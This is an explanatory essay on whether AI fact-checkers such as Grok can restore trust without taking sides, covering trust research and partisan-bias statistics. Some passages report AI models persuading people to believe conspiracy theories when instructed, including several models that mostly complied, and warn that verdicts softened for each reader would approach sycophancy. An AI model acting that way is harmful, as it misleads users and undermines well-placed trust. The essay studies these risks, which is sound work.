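# Can AI fact-checking restore trust without becoming a partisan arbiter?

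## How fact-checking works and how AI came to do it

Fact-checking means testing a public statement against evidence and publishing the result, usually with a verdict such as true, false, misleading or unverifiable. Magazines have long checked their own articles before printing them. The newer kind checks what politicians, officials and others have already said in public, and it has grown quickly. The *2026 census* by the Reporters' Lab, a research centre at Duke University, counted 437 active projects in 116 countries (Ryan, 2026), up from about 180 at the end of 2016.

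Until recently, people did nearly all fact-checking. Since 2025, AI systems have done much of it publicly, especially on X (formerly Twitter). Chatbots there reply to users who ask whether a post is true, and other programs draft the short corrections that X displays under posts. Most research on these systems comes from the United States, where supporters of the two main parties disagree about many facts and about who should settle them.

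### One claim, step by step

If a candidate for governor posts that violent crime has doubled under the present governor, a fact-checker first has to decide whether to check the claim. It must be checkable, unlike the opinion that the governor is "soft on crime", and evidence must be available. It also helps if many people have seen the post.

The checker next restates the claim so that it can be tested against evidence. "Violent crime" might mean murders alone or a whole class of offences. "Doubled" might refer to the number of offences or to the number per 100,000 residents, and the checker has to choose a starting date for "under the present governor". Suppose the checker takes the claim to mean that the rate of reported violent crime in the last full year was at least twice the rate in the year before the governor took office. This step matters because a generous restatement and a strict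 one can lead to different verdicts on the same sentence.

The checker then finds the police statistics, asks the campaign where its figure came from, and perhaps looks at surveys of victims, because many victims never go to the police. If the rate rose from 400 to 520 per 100,000, that is a 30% increase, not a doubling, so the claim as restated is false. Another checker might prefer "misleading", because crime did rise a good deal. If the police had changed how they counted crimes halfway through the period, the right verdict might be "unverifiable". Finally, the checker writes up the figures, sources and reasoning so that a reader who distrusts the verdict can check them.

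Computer scientists divide the job in much the same way. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) lists claim detection, evidence retrieval, verdict prediction and justification production. In the example, one program would pick the sentence about crime out of a long speech and another would search for the police table. A third would compare the two and label the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence to judge. The last would write the explanation. Research now extends to writing the full article, and *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that generates the kind of long piece a professional could publish.

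That list has no separate step for restating the claim. A chatbot that answers in one go does this implicitly, and need not show which version of the claim it tested. The handling of evidence has been another weak point. Automated fact-checking systems treat their evidence documents as factual, so somebody has to choose trustworthy ones beforehand, as *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) explains. Predicting a verdict from documents that someone else has found is a much smaller task than checking a claim, yet only 31% of earlier papers that set out to automate fact-checking included any method for retrieving evidence, according to an analysis cited in *Show Me the Work* (2025).

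Some fact-checks depend on evidence that nobody has gathered yet. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes election rumours that start from a video of a ballot worker doing something odd. Someone who knows the circumstances has to investigate and explain what happened, which in DiResta's experience an AI generally cannot do.

### What a language model does, and what retrieval adds

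Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, now attempt all these steps at once. Developers train an LLM by having it repeatedly predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, and adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors. Further training turns it from a program that continues text into one that answers questions.

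If a user asks such a model about the crime claim and gives it nothing else, the model produces the answer that patterns in its training text make likely. That answer may well be right, since the training text contains many true statements about crime. But the model has not consulted any table, and if the police published last year's figures after its training text ends, it can still produce a fluent, confident number. Researchers call this hallucination. Gavi's *AI shows promise in the fight against fake news* cites the AI scientist Thanh Thi Nguyen, who compares LLMs to machines for imitating language and warns against mistaking them for lie detectors.

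With retrieval, the system searches for documents related to the question, either on the web or in a chosen collection, and adds their text to the question before the model answers. Given the police table, the model only has to compare two numbers instead of reproducing a figure from training. In February 2026, Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* tested six commercial chatbots on 2,100 questions about same-day news. Many of the chatbots answered over 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, far more than a model could with only its training text.

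Retrieval depends on the quality of the documents and on whether the model can reach them. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims, in which the models did better when researchers supplied selected evidence. On the open web, a model may never reach the best source. DiResta found that state and local government sites frequently block automated visitors, so a bot checking an election rumour has to wait until a reporter or fact-checker repeats what an official has already said.

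AI fact-checkers can also rely on outdated training text. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI-drafted correction that cited ABC News, dated an incident to September 2025, and added that this was after Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021. The program seems to have combined a current news report with information several years out of date, though only its developer could confirm this. The people who rated the draft kept it from being published.

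### Three ways of organising the work

Professional fact-checkers are mostly journalists in small organisations. Many belong to the International Fact-Checking Network, whose code requires members to disclose their funding, ownership, methods and correction policies, and to document each check so that others can replicate it. In the network's survey for its *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% of the 141 organisations that responded had ten or fewer full-time employees. Teams of that size can check only a small fraction of the claims that circulate, and they mostly pick ones that look wrong. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) examined about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations and found that only 8% were "true". In the network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI into their work, mainly for research and translation, and few expect it to take the leading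 role in fact-checking.

In volunteer systems, users both write the fact-checks and judge them. The others are modeled on Community Notes, which began as a pilot on Twitter (now X) in January 2021. A volunteer writes a short note with a source, other volunteers rate it, and a formula displays it to everyone only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. By October 2026, volunteers and, more recently, AI programs had written over 3.1 million notes, and those notes had received 235 million ratings. Most notes are never displayed. Contributors may write a note saying that a post is accurate, but Wack and Warren confirmed in X's published code that such notes cannot be displayed, however well people rate them.

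With a chatbot, the user picks the claim, and nobody reviews the answer before it appears. On X, a user who doubts a post can reply to it and tag Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, or the account of the AI search company Perplexity, and the answer appears in the same thread. Wack and Warren studied such questions from January and February 2026 and found that Grok typically replied in 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts in their final sample, only 3.3% ever displayed a Community Note, and the typical note arrived 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. The mix of verdicts also differed. When Grok gave a plain true or false verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. That figure relies on Grok's own judgement, but it suggests that people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones, and the two older arrangements do little for people who doubt accurate posts. The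 advantage of a note is that everyone who sees the post can see it, whereas *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that Grok's replies typically reach only small audiences.

The three arrangements also draw on one another. The Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM examined replies from Grok and Perplexity for Deepfake Watch's *Grok Your Facts?* and found that many cited fact-checkers, including BOOM, as evidence. A chatbot may therefore be repeating a professional fact-checker's verdict. If professional fact-checking outlets closed, chatbots would lose some of their better sources.

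### From spotting claims to answering them

Early automated systems assisted human fact-checkers. ClaimBuster, a 2017 system described in *Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), had four components, which monitored documents, spotted claims in them, matched each claim to existing fact-checks, and looked for evidence to test the claim. Matching saves labour because politicians often repeat claims. If a second candidate repeated a claim that had already been checked, the system could bring up the earlier verdict. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) also says the technique is useful because it saves people from verifying the same claim twice. Matching doesn't help with new claims, which have no earlier fact-check to match.

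Meanwhile, the largest platforms paid professional fact-checkers. PolitiFact's *Meta ending third party fact checking partnership* describes Meta's programme for Facebook and Instagram, in which Meta referred possibly false posts to fact-checkers, who chose which to check by their own editorial standards. When they found a post false or misleading, Meta showed it to fewer people and notified those who had shared it. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end the programme in the United States and introduce its own version of Community Notes. The programme continued elsewhere, and Meta's *Community Notes PAO* describes the expansion of notes to other countries as still in preparation.

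Fact-checkers well beyond the United States relied on Meta's money. The organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed got an average of 45.5% of their revenue from Meta's programme in 2024 and 34.3% in 2025. Ryan counted 10 new fact-checking projects in 2025 and more than 30 that stopped, with the American total falling from 65 to 61. Philanthropic and government funding also shrank in that period, so Meta's decision cannot account for all of the losses.

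Chatbots arrived in public threads just as this was happening. xAI had launched Grok in November 2023 and, as DW reported, opened it to non-paying users in December 2024. On 7 March 2025, X began letting users call Grok into a conversation by tagging it. Over the next six months, "@grok is this true?" became the most common message to the chatbot, according to Indicator's *Grok is this true*, a report on research by Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand.

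That research provides the best measure of scale, though its total has changed with each revision. An early draft estimated almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity. In February 2026, *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) raised the count to 1,671,841 requests in English between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The September 2026 version, which Wack and Warren cite, puts the total for the same months at 1,555,275, or more than 6,000 a day. These totals exclude private conversations with chatbots and requests in other languages, but they include some requests that are jokes or jabs at the person who posted. Bobek and colleagues sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok in many languages between March and May 2025 and classed 17.8% as requests for verification. The samples and definitions differ too much to compare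 this figure directly with the 7.6%, but by either measure fact-checking is a common use of these bots, though far from the main one.

The last change brought AI into the volunteer system. On 1 July 2025, X announced that outside developers could build programs to propose Community Notes. Its slogan was "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge." (The Week, *A new era for fact checking on social media*, 2025). The first program started on 2 September. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's own team, reports that by June 2026 a program run by X was writing 52% of the notes that readers saw. People still rate every note, and their ratings decide whether it appears.

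### What such a system would have to do

To restore trust without taking sides, an AI fact-checker would have to give accurate verdicts that people in opposing political camps believe.

A system can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. A chatbot could get the crime figures right, and the candidate's supporters could still dismiss the answer because of who owns the chatbot. Both camps could accept a wrong verdict if they share a mistaken belief about crime. A system could even be accurate and widely believed while checking only one party's candidates. A review of its verdicts would find no mistakes, but the other party's errors would go unmentioned. Giving each party the same number of "false" verdicts would not help, because if one party's candidates had made more false claims that month, the equal count would be inaccurate. The question is whether a single system can meet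 all three demands on the same claims, and how people who distrust one another could tell that it had.

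## Trust: what restoring it means, and what AI verdicts do to belief

Suppose a supporter of the candidate in the crime example tells a pollster she does not trust Grok. Later she tags Grok under the candidate's post, reads in its reply that violent crime rose by 30%, and stops believing that it doubled. Whether she trusts Grok depends on which of at least four meanings of "trust" we use.

Stated trust is what people report when asked whether they trust a source. Use is the decision to consult it. Belief change is the shift in what they think is true after reading its verdict. All three are facts about the audience that researchers can measure with polls, platform records and experiments. Trustworthiness is a fact about the source, which deserves trust if it is competent, honest and reliable, whether or not anybody trusts it. The candidate's supporter stated no trust in Grok, but she used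 it and changed her belief. Whether Grok deserved her reliance depends on the police table and on how Grok handles other claims, and can't be determined from her behaviour.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who devoted the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures to trust, argues that people should aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. They should trust sources that deserve it and refuse to trust those that do not, since trusting a liar and distrusting an honest expert are both mistakes. On this view, developers who want to restore trust have to make their fact-checker trustworthy and give people a way to tell that it is, not just try to change the audience's attitudes.

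To see why the distinction matters, suppose two fact-checkers judge the same 100 claims, and readers already hold the right view on 50 of them. The accurate checker is right on 95 claims, but many readers dislike it. They accept its verdict on only 40 claims and keep their own view on the other 60, so they end up right on 68 (38 of the 40 and 30 of the 60). The popular checker is right on only 40 claims, but readers accept its verdict on 90. They end up right on 41, which is worse than if they had read nothing. Yet the popular checker would get higher trust ratings in polls, probably attract more visitors, and change more beliefs in experiments.

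If a checker is right on a share *a* of claims, readers were right beforehand on a share *p*, and they accept a share *t* of its verdicts, then they end up right on a share *ta* + (1 − *t*)*p* of the claims. This share rises with *t* only if *a* is greater than *p*. If readers accepted verdicts on ten more claims, they would gain 4.5 correct beliefs with the accurate checker and lose one with the popular checker. The formula assumes that readers accept right and wrong verdicts equally often. If people could sense when a verdict was wrong, the popular checker would do less damage, and several of the experiments below bear on whether they can.

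Readers do not see *a*. Alvin Goldman's 2001 paper *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* considers a layperson faced with two experts who contradict each other on a subject the layperson cannot judge directly. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of the experts' competence (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

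Each is harder to use when the expert is an AI. A layperson often cannot test an argument and has to judge by who seems to answer objections better, and LLMs produce fluent answers to almost anything. Agreement adds little if one expert repeats another, so two chatbots that rely on the same PolitiFact article amount to roughly one opinion. Chatbots have almost no credentials, and the interests behind them are those of the companies that build them, which outsiders can only partly observe. Goldman thinks track records may be the layperson's best evidence, because some expert claims become checkable later. Someone who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day. Political claims can rarely be checked so clearly, as the choice between "false" and "misleading" for the crime figure showed.

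In a Pew Research Center survey, 79% of Americans were very or somewhat confident that they would know what steps to take to check a news story. Only a quarter had that confidence in other people, and Republicans and Democrats were about equally doubtful. Knowing the steps doesn't mean being able to carry them out, however, and about half of adults said that it is difficult to determine what is true when they get news.

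### What people say about fact-checkers, and what labels do anyway

Americans' stated trust in fact-checkers differs by party. A 2019 Pew survey, cited in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025), found Republicans far more likely than Democrats to say that fact-checkers tend to favour one side. In December 2025, Democrats were still much more likely than Republicans to believe that journalists serve the public, according to the Pew Research Center's *Democrats are much more confident than Republicans that journalists act*. Most professional fact-checkers are journalists, so this gap probably affects trust in them too.

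Stated trust can also change quickly. The polling centre AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least a moderate amount of trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% to 49% between 2024 and 2026, while the share among Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. In between, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The agencies themselves may also have changed, but if the quality of their information had driven the answers, both parties would probably have moved in the same direction.

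When people are asked in general terms what makes information factual, their criteria have nothing to do with party. AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026) surveyed 1,036 adults on this question. Of these, 71% said it was extremely or very important that the information explain how it was gathered, 63% that it include more than one viewpoint, and only 21% that they agree with it. Still, a chatbot that shows its method may not win everyone's trust, because the swing in trust in federal agencies suggests that people do not apply such criteria evenly to their own side and the other.

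But low stated trust in fact-checkers is a poor guide to what a fact-check does. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, Martel and Rand (2024) validated a measure of trust in fact-checkers on 1,000 people, then pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants judged true and false news posts and were randomly assigned to see either no labels or warnings on a high proportion of the false posts.

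The labels cut belief in false posts by an average of 27.6% and the intention to share them by 24.7%, according to *Fact-checking works* (2024), a summary by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es. Among people with low trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%. Distrust therefore weakened the labels' effect, roughly halving it for belief, but did not eliminate it.

The Psychologist reports two possible explanations from the researchers. People may accept a particular label while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, and they may worry about their reputation if they share something that carries a warning. The second could explain why people share less, though not why they believe less. *Warning labels from fact checkers work* (2024) suggests a third explanation, that politically engaged Republicans may express distrust in polls because others have cued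 them to do so rather than out of deep conviction. If so, the party gap in surveys partly reflects what people feel they ought to say.

It is less clear whether a label from an AI works better or worse than one from a person. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) describes the earlier evidence as mixed and cites a 2020 experiment in which labels from fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than labels from AI did.

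A newer result suggests the opposite for Republicans. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, recruited 1,450 Republicans for a simulated social media feed. The posts endorsed real statements by Donald Trump, most of them false, and carried either no label or a label from AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes. Hegemann preregistered the study, fixing the plan before collecting the data in September 2025. Labels as a group lowered engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points from a baseline of 57.5%. AI labels reduced engagement most, while labels from independent fact-checkers did not reliably change it.

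That last result does not necessarily contradict Martel and Rand, who measured a different outcome. Hegemann counted reactions, reposts and comments, so a reader who believed the label and left an angry comment would still count as engaged. The overall effect is also small. Hegemann suggests, plausibly, that Republicans may see AI as less biased than fact-checkers or other users, but the experiment did not test this. It also used a generic AI label rather than naming a product with a known owner.

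### When the chatbot has a name

Only 9% of US voters in a poll by the newsletter Anchor Change said they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or to make a decision as a voter. Many more probably see AI answers without asking for them, for instance above search results. On X, where people question Grok in public, they seem to rely less on the volunteers who write Community Notes. A working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, described by Indicator, took the trend in Community Notes activity before Grok's arrival and projected it forward by three months. Requests for notes, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Something else on X may explain the shortfall, but it is consistent with people treating Grok as a replacement.

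Renault and colleagues found in their 2025 data that people who ask Grok for fact-checks on X are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. Both bots answer on X, so the platform's political make-up alone cannot explain the difference. Members of both parties were more likely to request checks on posts by Republicans. Some may have wanted to know the answer and others may have wanted something to use in an argument, but the records don't show which.

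Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment in which 1,592 American participants read fact-checks by the chatbots. The verdicts shifted the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Responses split by party when participants knew the verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. The name attached to the verdict therefore affected belief change as well as stated trust. Whether people trust AI fact-checks also depends on the system, since these two did the same job on the same platform and were received differently.

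In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, both using GPT 5.1 with web search. Each could search only outlets on its own side and had instructions to convey that side's principles. Each began its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", cited at least three sources from its own side, and added one or two fact-checking sources such as Snopes where possible. Participants saw example outlets instead of political labels, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one chatbot and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and most recognised the slant.

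In Study 1, 412 American adults rated how far they trusted eight political headlines, on a scale from 1 to 5. They then questioned one chatbot about four headlines and the other about the rest, and rated each headline again. In Study 2, 293 adults did the same but chose one chatbot for all eight. The measure is called "trust", but it is trust in the headline, so a change in it is belief change in the sense used here. The average changes were as follows.

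| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 (both chatbots) | Study 2 (chosen chatbot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts moved people in the right direction even when the chatbot leaned the other way politically. The perceived political distance between participant and chatbot made no significant difference for false headlines, and for true ones it mattered only when the headline favoured the other party. In that case, trust rose less when a chatbot the participant saw as politically distant confirmed the headline than when one closer to the middle did.

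In Study 2, 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Their choices did little visible harm in this experiment because both chatbots were right about most headlines, though the right-leaning one was slightly less accurate. Conservatives still ended up trusting true headlines somewhat less than liberals did. He et al. think some conservatives' distrust of sites like Snopes may partly explain the difference.

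This reassuring finding has limits. Everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group that only rated the headlines twice, although rating twice is unlikely to explain why trust rose after "True" and fell after "False". More importantly, the chatbots were partisan in tone and sources but had to consult neutral fact-checkers where they could. If partisans choose chatbots whose verdicts also favour their side, the same habit of choosing could move the two sides' beliefs further apart. On X, Grok and Perplexity sometimes give opposite verdicts on the same post.

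Telling people outright that a chatbot is biased against them has a larger effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that conflicts with the consensus among academic economists, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Before talking with ChatGPT, some participants read nothing, some read a general warning that AI may be biased, and some read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party. The strongest message added facts about the politics of Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes ChatGPT, with a photograph. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds over three rounds of conversation.

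Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest message it fell by 0.86, or 28% less. The share of people who fully reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. The general warning made almost no difference, so the claim that the AI favoured the other party caused the loss. The loss did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. People who read the strongest message wrote more and argued more, which looks more like defending their side than losing interest.

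Both versions of the message were factual. Republicans read that Altman had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. A critic from either party can therefore make the same product look hostile without lying. Better verdicts would not change the facts that such attacks use.

The results of this experiment and the one by He and colleagues are more compatible than they may seem. Most of the persuasive effect remained in both. DiGiuseppe and Robison explicitly drew attention to bias, while He and colleagues only let participants infer it. The tasks also differed. Participants had to accept less from a chatbot that cited a source for a specific headline than from one that argued that rent control reduces the supply of affordable housing. Economists may agree about rent control, but that claim is broader than a claim that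 an event took place.

### Wrong verdicts persuade too

Early results with AI fact-checks were much worse. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines. Half the headlines were true, and equal numbers favoured each party. Participants saw no fact-checks, human fact-checks, or answers from ChatGPT 3.5, which appeared either automatically or when they clicked a button. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it.

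The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and 6 of the 20 false ones has a discernment of 60% − 30% = 30 points. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT's answers did not raise it. Participants who were shown them automatically scored 4.5 points lower than those who saw no fact-check, a difference that could easily be chance.

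The AI's verdicts did affect what people believed. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only 3 of the 20 true ones. It labelled 4 true headlines false and gave an uncertain verdict on the other 13. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when the model labelled them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when its verdict was uncertain. The model had no web search, and its checks were far weaker than the human checks DeVerna and colleagues compared them with. Their study therefore shows how a weak checker affects people who are willing to consider its verdicts, but provides little evidence about whether people prefer human fact-checkers because they are human.

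He and colleagues, using a far better system, still found that its errors persuaded people. Their table allows a rough test of the assumption behind the two imaginary checkers. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered trust about as much as a right one raised it. For false headlines, a wrong "True" raised trust by only 0.45 or 0.27 points, while a right "False" lowered it by 0.78 or 0.85. So readers have some sense of when a false story is false, but hardly any protection against an AI that dismisses a true one. These comparisons are only approximate, because the wrong verdicts were not assigned at random and the headlines that misled the chatbots may have been unusual in other ways.

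An inconclusive verdict is the honest answer when evidence is insufficient, but it can still change what readers believe. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, an unsure answer made people more likely to believe false headlines, though this result rests on just two headlines. In the studies by He and colleagues, "Unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, while trust in true ones fell in Study 1 and rose slightly in Study 2. Some readers evidently take an inconclusive verdict as a hint about whether a headline is true, but they interpret that hint differently.

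AI can mislead people about as effectively as it can inform them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and an LLM then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief on a scale from 0 to 100 fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued in favour. The difference in size was not significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results.

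Misleading participants did little or nothing to reduce their trust in the AI. In the first experiment, the misled participants' trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 among people whom the AI had talked out of a theory. The misled group also rated the AI's arguments as stronger and considered it no more biased. The difference in trust is small, and when Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, they found a slight advantage in trust for the AI that argued against the theories.

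The truth still had some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of participants changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When a second AI corrected the false claims straight afterwards, belief fell below its starting level. Participants were also much more willing to change what they would post in public after hearing a theory refuted than after hearing it defended.

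The developer's choices also mattered. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the increase in belief to 4.55 points and left its ability to refute conspiracy theories roughly unchanged. GPT-5.2, a newer model, mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories, and belief fell by 14 points even when the researchers had told it to raise belief. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied. People could not reliably protect themselves, so their protection depended on how the system behaved. But requiring accuracy was not a full safeguard, because a model can select true facts that together suggest a false conclusion.

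An experiment showing that AI changes people's beliefs doesn't show that AI can restore trust, because the same experiment with a worse model or different instructions might show nearly as much change. Persuasive power is no evidence of trustworthiness. To tell whether people were right to change their minds, we need to know independently how often the verdicts are correct, and on which kinds of claims.

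### Raising trust by changing the words

Stated trust can also rise when only the wording changes. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) took ten opinion headlines that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster. In the first experiment, an LLM replaced charged words with milder ones. In "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", for example, "attack" became "criticism" and "license" became "permission". The changes had no detectable effect on the 176 conservatives who read the headlines.

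In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences in a conservative style. It now described the same order as one that people viewed as permitting discrimination. Conservatives rated the reworded headlines 0.37 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale, and liberals' ratings also rose, by 0.16 points. Readers were also more open to considering the article's perspective.

This result is tempting for a fact-checker but slightly dangerous, because rewording can change the claim. A separate panel of conservative raters compared the original and reworded versions, and in 38.1% of their judgements a factual claim had changed. In the example, "This order permits discrimination" is a claim about the order, while "people view this order as permitting discrimination" is a claim about opinion, which a sceptic can accept without agreeing that the order permits discrimination. Readers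 may trust the new version more partly because it asserts less. A verdict softened in the same way could become more acceptable because it no longer judges whether the claim is true, and a system that softened verdicts separately for each reader would be close to sycophancy.

The researchers also had six LLMs simulate the human readers. All six wrongly predicted that the word swaps would work. A developer who tested a fact-checker's wording on simulated conservatives could badly misjudge how real ones would respond.

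### How long the effects last

The best evidence on how long the effects last concerns belief. Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had earlier found that short conversations with an LLM durably lowered belief in conspiracy theories, mostly old ones about which plenty of evidence had accumulated. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tried the method within days of the attempt on Trump's life in July 2024 (472 participants) and the fatal shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 participants). All participants held some conspiratorial view of the event.

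Talking to the LLM lowered participants' belief in their own theory by about 7 points out of 100, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject. It also lowered belief more than a static list of the known facts did, by 5.6 points in one experiment and 6.5 in the other. Republicans believed the theories more strongly at first, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the parties in how much the conversation reduced belief. When little was known about the gunman who attacked Trump, the model relied less on evidence and more on urging people to wait for the facts.

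Conversations that lowered belief in a conspiracy did not always increase trust in the official account. After the attempt on Trump's life, they had no significant effect on trust, perhaps because there was no clear official explanation yet. After Kirk's death, they raised trust by about 5 points compared with an unrelated conversation, but not significantly more than reading a list of facts did.

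The follow-ups gave mixed results. People who had talked to the LLM about the first attempt on Trump's life were less likely to think that the truth about the second attempt, about two months later, would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, 872 participants answered questions about a newer attack, on a church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had made no significant difference to conspiracy beliefs about that attack (−0.46 points), although general belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) also resurveyed American voters who had received AI-written warnings about false election claims shortly before the 2024 vote. The second survey, one to three weeks later, covered belief in those claims and trust in elections.

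None of these experiments measures lasting trust in an AI fact-checker. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest to testing whether people would return by asking participants how willing they would be to let an AI challenge their opinions again. Participants who had read that ChatGPT favoured the other party were less willing, and their general trust in chatbots was slightly lower. But participants answered minutes after a single conversation. People who use a fact-checker for months will see it make mistakes, hear politicians attack it, and sometimes read that their own side was wrong. To find out whether trust survives that, researchers would have to follow the same people throughout, know which verdicts were right, and record whether people kept consulting the checker after it ruled against them.

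## What would make a fact-checker partisan

A fact-checker is partisan if it treats claims differently because of the side they come from or help, rather than because the evidence differs. If an AI fact-checker labels twice as many posts "false" from one party as from the other, the first party's supporters will probably call it partisan. They may be right, but a checker that has done nothing wrong can produce the same difference. The accusation may refer to any of five complaints, and each needs its own evidence.

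| Charge | In the crime example | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal flagging | The checker labels more of the candidate's posts false than the governor's | A count of "false" verdicts for each side |
| Unequal errors | It rejects more of the candidate's true claims, or lets more of the governor's false ones pass | Error rates for each side, on claims whose truth someone has established independently |
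| Speaker bias | It accepts a murder figure from the governor and rejects the same figure from the candidate | Verdicts on identical claims under randomly assigned names |
| Unequal selection | It examines most of the candidate's speeches and few of the governor's | The full pool of claims it could have checked, with a record of which it chose |
| Ruling on values | It rates "soft on crime" false | Judgements from people in both camps on whether any evidence could settle the claim |

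A checker can deserve one of these complaints without the others. For example, a checker that rates both "soft on crime" and "heartless towards the poor" false oversteps with both parties by ruling on values, but it is partisan only if its rulings tend to help one of them. Unequal flagging is the easiest complaint to prove, but it is the weakest evidence that the checker is at fault.

### Equal treatment, unequal flags

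Suppose two camps post 1,000 claims each. A fact-checker flags as false 80% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones, whichever camp posted them.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims posted | 200 | 100 |
| True claims posted | 800 | 900 |
| False claims flagged (80%) | 160 | 80 |
| True claims flagged (5%) | 40 | 45 |
| Total flags | 200 | 125 |

Camp A gets 75 more flags than Camp B, although the checker's error rates are the same for both. If a share *b* of a camp's claims is false, and the checker catches a share *s* of false claims and wrongly flags a share *f* of true ones, it flags *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f* of that camp's claims. The difference between two camps' flag rates is the difference in *b* multiplied by (*s* − *f*), here 0.10 × 0.75, or 75 claims in every 1,000. It disappears only if both camps post equally many false claims, or if *s* equals *f*, meaning the checker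 flags true claims as readily as false ones. Better checkers make the difference larger, and a perfect one would flag 200 claims from Camp A and 100 from Camp B.

To equalise the flags, the checker would have to treat the camps differently. Removing every wrong flag on Camp A's true claims would not be enough, because the 160 correct flags would still exceed Camp B's total of 125. The checker could bring Camp A down to 125 by catching only 85 of its 200 false claims, or 42.5% instead of 80%. Or it could bring Camp B up to 200 by wrongly flagging 120 of its true claims instead of 45, which would raise the error rate on those claims from 5% to 13.3%. Anyone who saw only the equal totals would think the checker was balanced.

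Camp B could also complain. Of the 125 flags on its claims, 45 (36%) are wrong, compared with 20% for Camp A. Camp B posts fewer false claims for the checker to catch, so mistakes make up a larger share of its flags. Given this difference, a checker that wrongly flags any true claims cannot have equal error rates for both camps and also be wrong in the same share of each camp's flags. Critics in either camp can therefore quote an accurate statistic that makes the checker look biased against them.

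### Whose posts get flagged

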